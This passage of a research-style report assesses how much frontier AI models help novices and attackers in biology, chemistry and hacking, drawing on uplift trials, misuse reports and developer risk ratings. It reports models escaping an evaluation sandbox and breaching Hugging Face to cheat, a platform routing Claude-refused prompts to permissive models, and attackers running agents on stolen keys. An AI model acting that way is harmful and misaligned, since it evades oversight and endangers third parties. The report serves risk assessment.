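With $m$ at 49.2% and $u$ at 25.3%, $k$ is at most about 51%, so the novices got right no more than about half of the questions that the model could have answered for them. Some may have used a weaker model, left out part of the question or rejected a correct answer. Most novices tried to check the models' output, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

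The same formula can be used to estimate how much better reasoning might help a user. If $k$ and $g$ stay the same, the user's score rises by $k-g$ times the rise in the model's score. With $k$ at 50% and $g$ at 5%, a ten-point gain for the model raises a novice's score by 4.5 points. But $k$ could also change, because a reasoning model might explain its answer more convincingly, need fewer follow-up questions, or confuse a novice with long answers.

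Hacking competitions show a similar gap. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, followed 41 people who used an AI assistant during a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. The researchers also ran 12 combinations of agent software and model on the same challenges. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96.

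Tang and colleagues analysed 2,299 chat messages and concluded that poor prompts and missing context held people back more often than the model's reasoning did. Experts gave the assistant technical detail, while less experienced players often repeated a request, hoping for a better answer. A few people with little or no hacking knowledge, however, used the assistant to learn what they needed and solved challenges they could not have solved otherwise.

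This was not a randomised trial, and it does not isolate the effect of human involvement. The agents could run tools and retry by themselves, and picking the best of 12 combinations afterwards favours the agents. Still, it suggests that a hacker who is bad at prompting may do better by handing the whole task to an agent, an option that a novice in a laboratory doesn't have.

### Why the two biology results are compatible

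The computer-based trial measured the written answers or programs people produced, while the laboratory trial measured the experiments they finished, which also required hands-on work. Much better advice can therefore lead to only a few more finished experiments, as in the earlier example of a task with one step that reasoning cannot improve.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, likewise suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The laboratory trial offers some direct support for this. AI users were ahead at nearly every intermediate step, and their clearest advantage was in cell culture, where the models' instructions were good. Cloning was different because the models' advice was often wrong.

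Some participants in the computer-based trial also had experience testing language models or writing prompts, while the laboratory participants took a four-hour course. If skill with AI matters as much as it seemed to in the hacking contest, this could explain part of the difference in results.

The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts who used frontier models to write a virology protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who used the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute does not report the internet group's success rate, so the absolute gain is unknown. If 20% of that group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be 54%, and if 60% had, it would be 88%. Either would be a large gain in writing protocols, but the result does not measure how many of the writers could have followed their own protocol.

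The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This is plausible, and it would matter for risk because such people also have fewer practical skills left to learn. The laboratory trial found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but it was a poor test of the idea because almost everyone in it was close to a beginner.

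### Earlier trials and newer models

Amazon has since run a much larger planning study, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with the internet alone and some with an unreleased reasoning model. Nobody carried out any part of a plan. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones had AI help.

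Most of the first six rows below come from the paper's list of earlier trials. The GPT-4o row comes from OpenAI's report on that model.

| Trial | AI available | People | Task | Result compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Models from summer 2023 | 15 teams | Biological planning | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | GPT-4 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written biology tasks | At most a mild gain, not significant |
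| Anthropic, 2024 | Claude 3 | 30 experts | Mixed | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, August 2024 | GPT-4o | Novices | Written biology questions | 50–70% correct, up from 20–30% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude | 8 | Laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 8 to 10 per group | Mainly biological planning | 2.53 times (Opus 4), 1.70 times (Sonnet 4) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several, early to mid-2025 | 57 | Computer-based biology | Odds 4.16 times as high |
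| Hong and colleagues | Several, mid-2025 | 153 | Laboratory work | No significant difference |
| Gupta and colleagues | Unreleased reasoning model | 527 | Planning in four fields | Clear uplift in the radiological field only |

Reasoning training was not necessary for a large gain on written biology questions, since GPT-4o, a chat model, already gave novices one. Taking the middle of each range, a rise from 25% to 60% is an odds ratio of 4.5, slightly higher than the one Zhang and colleagues found a year later. The results therefore don't support a steady rise that sped up with reasoning models. They also don't show that reasoning added nothing, because the questions, participants and marking all differed.

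GPT-4's much smaller effect is hard to compare with GPT-4o's for the same reasons. Half of the participants in the GPT-4 study were experts, who had less to gain, and small trials can easily miss a real effect. The difference between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 is also uncertain because each group had only eight to ten people.

Amazon's study has the strictest definition of uplift. AI counted as materially helpful in a field only if at least one rating improved by 10% of its scale and the improvement was statistically significant in two comparisons. One compared people who planned with the model from the start to people who had only the internet. In the other, people used the model on a second day to revise plans they had made without it.

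The model gave no material uplift on biological plans. It improved some non-technical parts of the revised chemical plans but not their technical content, and the change fell short of the threshold. This is the main trial with people that covers chemistry. It found no sign that the large gains from reasoning on tests such as ChemIQ helped non-experts plan an attack, although it was not designed to test skill at reading molecules.

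The chemical result shows another gap between a model's output and what its users achieve. Experts rated the instruction in 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans as equal to an expert's or better, yet the plans were not technically better than those from the internet group. The internet may already have offered enough for a plan of that length, or people may have been unable to combine good advice into a coherent plan.

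The second-day comparison favours the model because the people who revised their plans had four more hours, and no group had the extra time without AI. Any improvement could therefore come partly from the extra time. This makes the lack of uplift in biology more convincing, but would make a modest positive result hard to interpret. A strict threshold can also hide smaller effects, so the study is better evidence against a large gain than against a small one.

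RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial of hacking commissioned by Britain's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted security challenges. The trial aimed to measure how access to AI affects attackers who are not experts. The effect of a rise in model scores is hardest to judge for this group. A model that solves 80% of a benchmark might add little to what a professional can already do, while a beginner might gain a great deal from it or might not know how to use it.

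### How much of the help came from reasoning models

None of these trials compares a reasoning model with a chat model, or one model at two levels of reasoning effort. Their control groups had only the internet, so the results measure the overall effect of AI rather than the effect of reasoning. A laboratory pilot with five people in each group gave its AI users a reasoning model, but its control group also had only the internet.

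The records of which models people used cannot fill this gap. In the Active Site trial, OpenAI's models accounted for 41.7% of the tokens, Google's Gemini 2.5 models for 32.6% and Anthropic's Claude models for 25.7%. OpenAI's share includes both reasoning models such as o3 and chat models such as GPT-4.5, and the Claude models could answer with or without extended thinking. Reasoning models probably accounted for much of the use, but these figures don't show how much. If the token counts include thinking, they would also be a misleading measure of use, because one long chain of thought can contain more tokens than dozens of short replies.

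In the computer-based trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 33.5% of the messages. Participants could also use o3 and o4-mini, so reasoning models handled at least a third of the messages and probably well over half. AI users' answers contained more step-by-step lists than the control group's, which Zhang and colleagues connect with the style of reasoning models. This suggests that participants copied or imitated the models' text, but it doesn't show that the reasoning made their answers more accurate.

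Even a complete breakdown by model would not show how useful o3 was, because participants chose their own models. o3 would look less useful than it was if people turned to it only for the hardest problems, and more useful if the most capable participants preferred it.

### A trial that would isolate reasoning

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers replace the loose term "human uplift study" with a statement of the AI system, human outcome, population and comparison. In a trial of test-time reasoning, the system would be a model at high reasoning effort, and the comparison would be the same model at its lowest effort, or with reasoning off if the model allows it, with the same tools, interface and instructions.

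For written tasks, each person could work under both conditions. Researchers would randomly assign each person's questions to high or low reasoning effort by the model, so differences in ability between people would largely cancel out. The interface would hide the effort setting and the chain of thought. Slow replies could still reveal the setting, and researchers could mask this by delaying the fast ones. But people who wait longer for each reply may ask fewer questions, which is a real effect of reasoning, so a second version of the trial should omit the added delays.

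Such a trial would not need many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates with a standard two-sided test, each condition needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent observations. Detecting a rise from 25% to 35% takes about 325 answers at each setting, or 33 people who each answer ten questions at high effort and ten at low effort. The real number would be higher because answers from the same person are not independent, but a hundred people would probably be enough.

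A laboratory version would be much harder. People learn from doing a task, so the same person couldn't be tested fairly under both conditions, and the researchers would need separate groups. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 60% to 70% on a task like cell culture would take about 350 people per group, and detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share who complete the whole sequence would take about 430. Active Site's trial had 153 people in total. Measuring how many steps each person completes would take fewer participants than counting only those who finish. A third group with only the internet would show whether either setting helped.

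Participants should include both novices and people with some training, who may be better able to use a good answer. Researchers should record whether each piece of advice was correct and whether the participant followed it. If high effort made the advice more accurate but did not improve participants' results, researchers could then tell whether participants had ignored the better advice or had failed to carry it out.

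## Recorded misuse and developers' risk ratings

Reports of real attacks show how people use AI models outside of research studies. There are now many such reports about hacking, few about biology, and none that are clearly about chemical weapons. Developers' risk ratings are based mostly on tests, because developers have to rate a model before release, when no one has yet had the chance to misuse it.

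*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 289 cyberattacks from January 2023 to mid-November 2026 in which attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of it. In all 27 attacks from 2024, the AI only assisted a human. It did some of the attack work itself in 13 of the 80 attacks from 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 from 2026 (45%). The tracker relies on published reports, and only 57 of the attacks were reported by two or more independent publishers. Security firms may also be more eager to write about autonomous attacks than about AI-written phishing emails, which would inflate the share of attacks in which AI did some of the work. But a rise from none to almost half in two years is probably too large for publicity alone to explain.

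### What attackers left to the models

In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign. According to AI Magazine (2026), the attackers used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to carry out complex hacking tasks and not just to give advice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes spies, criminals and a lone political activist working the same way.

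Google has reported a similar progression. In May 2026, its *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case of an attacker having a zero-day exploit that Google believed AI had produced. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* summarises a later Google report on agents that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports a November attack that Google believes is the first that AI ran from start to finish.

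| Attackers | What the AI did | What people did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Rebuilt malware when security products detected it, ran phishing, sorted stolen data | Set targets and refined the workflows | Anthropic |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Looked for unknown flaws in security products, then wrote and tested exploits | Built the workflows and took part in some break-ins | Anthropic |
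| Suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters criminals | Nearly all the work of taking login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours | Directed the operation | Anthropic |
| French-speaking activist | Helped develop and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw, which worked on at least four websites | Chose political targets and directed the agents | Anthropic |
| Suspected criminals | Scanned for credentials, collected them and fixed problems along the way | Made the first break-in and wrote the instructions | SiliconANGLE |
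| Russian-speaking hackers | Inferred flaws from newly published patches, then wrote and ran exploits | Built the system and gave it access to models | Otto |

Some of this work clearly calls for reasoning. The Chinese-speaking group's agents read a product's code, hypothesized about possible flaws, wrote exploits and revised them after each test on a laboratory copy. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The task resembles CyberGym, where GPT-5 solved nearly three times as many problems with extended reasoning, so longer reasoning probably helped here too.

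However, the records can't confirm that. Apart from one case in which someone copied a model's abilities, all of Anthropic's cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its strongest ones. Many of these models can work with or without extended thinking, and Anthropic does not report which setting the attackers used. Much of the harm came from persistence and scale rather than difficult reasoning. For example, one group found a way into an AI company's systems and tried it, with small changes, on about thirty companies in four days.

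Anthropic reached a similar view after studying 832 accounts it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how they orchestrate AI, not in their technical skill. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that about two thirds of the accounts used AI to write malware, but only 6.5% used it to move through a network after a break-in. The firm adds that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that the most sophisticated attackers may avoid them for that reason.

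Attackers can also get test-time compute free by stealing API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI account. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and some of the ShinyHunters affiliates switched to their victims' keys after breaking in. The earlier estimates of cost per successful attack assumed that attackers pay for their tokens, but an attacker with a stolen key is limited instead by how long the owner takes to notice.

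By late 2026, attackers had also used AI agents to breach critical infrastructure. *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that four of Switzerland's first five confirmed attacks with AI agents succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. The FBI has warned of similar attacks on governments and police forces (The Hacker News, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government*, 2026).

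The clearest demonstration of skill outside a test involved no malicious user, so it isn't a case of misuse. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking evaluation had used an unknown vulnerability to get out of their isolated environment. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems and took information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the episode as a failure of both containment and alignment. The episode shows that models could chain together the steps of a real intrusion without a person directing each one.

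### Defensive use and the PHP flaws of October 2026

The same skills can help defenders. CSIS reports that AI systems in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

But attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw it corrects. On 21 October 2026, developers released fixes for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Otto reports that most did not work and were probably AI-generated.

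Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count includes attacks that didn't use AI, and it can also rise when defenders detect more attacks, so nobody can say how much of the increase is due to better models.

### Biology and chemistry

Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes five biology cases. Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish such evidence about its own platform. The users were working scientists who got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and several of them were on state-supported projects. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

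In one case, a safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. The platform's developer later changed it to use more permissive models for prompts that Claude would refuse, which meant the scientists might still get help.

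In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited this work to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. By contrast, a customer of a reseller had the much newer Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on poxviruses, including the central hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. The filters did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Reasoning models do well at this kind of planning in tests, but completing the experiment would take much more work.

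The last two cases, which concerned venoms and toxins, are the closest the report comes to a chemistry case. Chemical weapons are not among its seven categories of harm. Both projects had largely therapeutic aims, and Anthropic's filters let most of the work through by design because the filters target known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

In one recorded case, attackers used a model to troubleshoot a physical weapon, though it was a rocket rather than a biological or chemical weapon. A group in northern Yemen had used Claude to write guidance software, and when a test launch apparently failed, they returned within hours to ask why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

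All these users already had expertise, equipment or institutional support, so their cases are a poor guide to what a novice could do, which is what most developers' biology tests try to measure. CSIS makes the general point that the same model can pose very different risks depending on what its user already has. A trained virologist with a laboratory may lack only a plan, while a novice also lacks materials and practical skill.

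No public case shows that AI helped anyone carry out a biological or chemical attack, but this is weak evidence that the models are safe. Such attacks are rare with or without AI. If they happen independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance of seeing none in $t$ years is

$$P(0)=e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Suppose that without AI there would be one serious attack every 20 years on average. The chance of two years passing without an attack would then be 90%. It would be 82% if AI doubled the rate of attacks, and 37% if AI made them ten times as frequent. Two years without an attack are therefore good evidence against an enormous effect, but almost no evidence against a doubling.

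Preparations for an attack should be more common than attacks, but they are also easier to hide. If five programmes used AI and each had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would be a 59% chance that none of them did. Scientists can use open-weight models on their own computers, and some of the scientists in Anthropic's cases used services that kept no record of their prompts.

The lack of reported attacks doesn't suggest hidden ones either, since we would also expect it if nobody had tried. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considered adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not regard its five cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

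### Ratings as precautions and as findings

Because there is so little recorded misuse in biology, developers have had to base their ratings on test scores. OpenAI rated o1 medium, then later replaced the scale it had used. A High rating in biology and chemistry now means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The first system OpenAI treated as High was ChatGPT agent, which combines reasoning with a browser and other tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that the decision was precautionary and that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system met the definition.

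The scores alone would not have required the decision. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. It had the highest score on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA but fell short of the median expert. SecureBio found the agent roughly equal to o3 except on tasks where searching for and combining sources helped. On ten literature-search questions that o3 usually got wrong, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The agent's advantage therefore came mostly from tools rather than better reasoning.

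OpenAI argued that a series of small improvements could together bring a model over the threshold. A few weeks later, it defended the release of gpt-oss partly by arguing that the model added little to what was already available. The two arguments are compatible, because the first concerns a model's total ability and the second concerns the difference one release makes. But only assessing total ability would reveal a gradual increase in danger.

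According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI applied the High safeguards to GPT-5's thinking model in August, again as a precaution and mainly to be ready for later updates. The model scored only one point higher than o3 on TroubleshootingBench, and o3 was still ahead on the tacit knowledge set. OpenAI did not treat GPT-5's fast chat model as High, but it later gave GPT-5.5 Instant, also a fast model, the High safeguards in both biology and hacking. A rule that applied only to models with long written reasoning would have missed GPT-5.5 Instant, even though OpenAI considered it worth guarding.

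These ratings cover both biology and chemistry, but there is little direct evidence for the chemistry part. OpenAI prioritises biology tests because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. Reasoning produced some of its largest gains on ChemIQ's questions about molecules, so a biology score could fail to reflect a jump in chemical ability.

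Anthropic had introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, also as a precaution, mainly to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. A separate concern is whether a model could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic says Opus 4 was clearly well below that level of ability. It can no longer say this of its current models, so it released Claude Fable 5 with limits on a wide range of biology questions whose answers have both beneficial and harmful uses.

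OpenAI rated GPT-5 below High for hacking ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a model released in March 2026, the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High ability in hacking. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the next level, Critical, for a model it was developing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then stated on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical.

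A model rated Critical can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI had direct evidence for this rating. Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it, and it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control. It also used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days) during a test on known ones. None of OpenAI's biology ratings is based on a comparable demonstration, partly because a company can safely attack its own copy of a browser but can't safely have a novice try to make a pathogen.

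| Date | Model | Field | Treatment | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Mainly biology | Stricter safeguards | Precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | High | Precaution |
| August 2025 | GPT-5's thinking model | Biology and chemistry | High | Precaution |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Biology and chemistry | High | Continued from earlier models |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Hacking | High | Tests did not show Critical ability |
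| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Biology | Stronger safeguards | Precaution |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Hacking | Possibly Critical | Precaution |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Hacking | Critical | Finding |

Evaluators do not always judge a higher-scoring model to be more dangerous. GPT-5's thinking model scored 41% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the GPT-5.5 checkpoint that SecureBio tested scored 52%. But CAISI found no broad increase in GPT-5.5's ability to help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security, compared with a version of GPT-5 without refusal training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives no scores from CAISI's tests, so it is hard to tell how small an increase they could have detected.

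### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI sells some of its models in a Pro version, which is the same model with parallel test-time compute. When it released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, the system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. Two outside researchers complained that OpenAI had published no safety evaluation of Pro, which they said was probably the best system in the world for several dangerous tasks. They had become interested after they accidentally ran the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro on LAB-Bench and noticed how well it did.

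The researchers thought it very unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's other safeguards. They worried instead that outsiders would underestimate what the best systems could do. Readers then pointed out that Pro was probably not a separate model, and that OpenAI had done the same with o3-pro in 2025. The researchers corrected their post but still wanted an independent team to test such systems soon after release.

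OpenAI gives its justification in other system cards, not in a reply to this complaint. It treats the ordinary model's results as "strong proxies" for Pro's and tests Pro separately where the extra compute could materially change the risk. It did this for GPT-5 in biology because the model was close to the High threshold, and it applied the High rating with or without parallel compute.

On the tacit knowledge set, GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' consensus score of 80% when refusals were excluded, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. If the set had 60 questions, Pro answered 49 correctly, one more than the experts. On a set of biochemistry tasks, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro 39.26%. The extra compute in Pro therefore added 6.94 points, about five times the 1.35-point gain from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5.

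OpenAI had decided in advance to investigate further if the biochemistry score rose by 30%. OpenAI appears to have meant percentage points, and Pro scored only 8.29 points higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking. As a proportion of GPT-5.4 Thinking's score, however, the gain was 27%, close to the threshold.

None of this would have changed GPT-5.5's biology rating, which was already High. Using the ordinary model as a proxy for Pro does little harm when the model is well inside a risk category, but near a boundary the two could belong in different categories. It also doesn't matter much whether OpenAI sells a Pro version, because a user can get part of the same benefit by asking the ordinary model many times and having another model choose the best answer.

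OpenAI took more account of test-time compute when rating hacking risk. To check that GPT-5.5 was below the Critical rating, OpenAI gave the model a large amount of test-time compute and automatic checks on its progress, and asked it to attack widely used, well-defended software. The model produced no working exploit of critical severity against the software's standard configurations. This result is much better evidence that the model is below Critical than a score at an ordinary compute budget would be.

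### What developers disclose about attempts and budgets

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, compared what seven developers had published about parallel compute in their safety tests. Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave details. Google DeepMind and Meta did not mention it, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had reported no tests at all. Meta has since published pass@10 scores for hacking.

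Even the developers that disclose their methods count success differently. For capture-the-flag tasks, Anthropic reported pass@30, which counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 30 attempts, and OpenAI reported pass@12. A model with an independent 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 46% chance of solving it within 12 attempts and a 79% chance within 30. A reader who compared the two companies' scores could mistake that gap for a large difference in skill.

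Biology scores have a similar problem. Anthropic reported pass@5 for some long virology tasks. For multiple-choice questions, OpenAI used the most common of 32 answers, which helps only if that answer is right. OpenAI's method is closer to the position of a user who can't recognise a correct answer.

Token budgets are harder to find than numbers of attempts. OpenAI reports running each capture-the-flag task 16 times for GPT-5.5, but does not report a limit on the length of a run. AISI's results show that this limit can matter as much as the choice of model. OpenAI did disclose that it ran GPT-5's dangerous-capability tests at a higher verbosity than customers could select.
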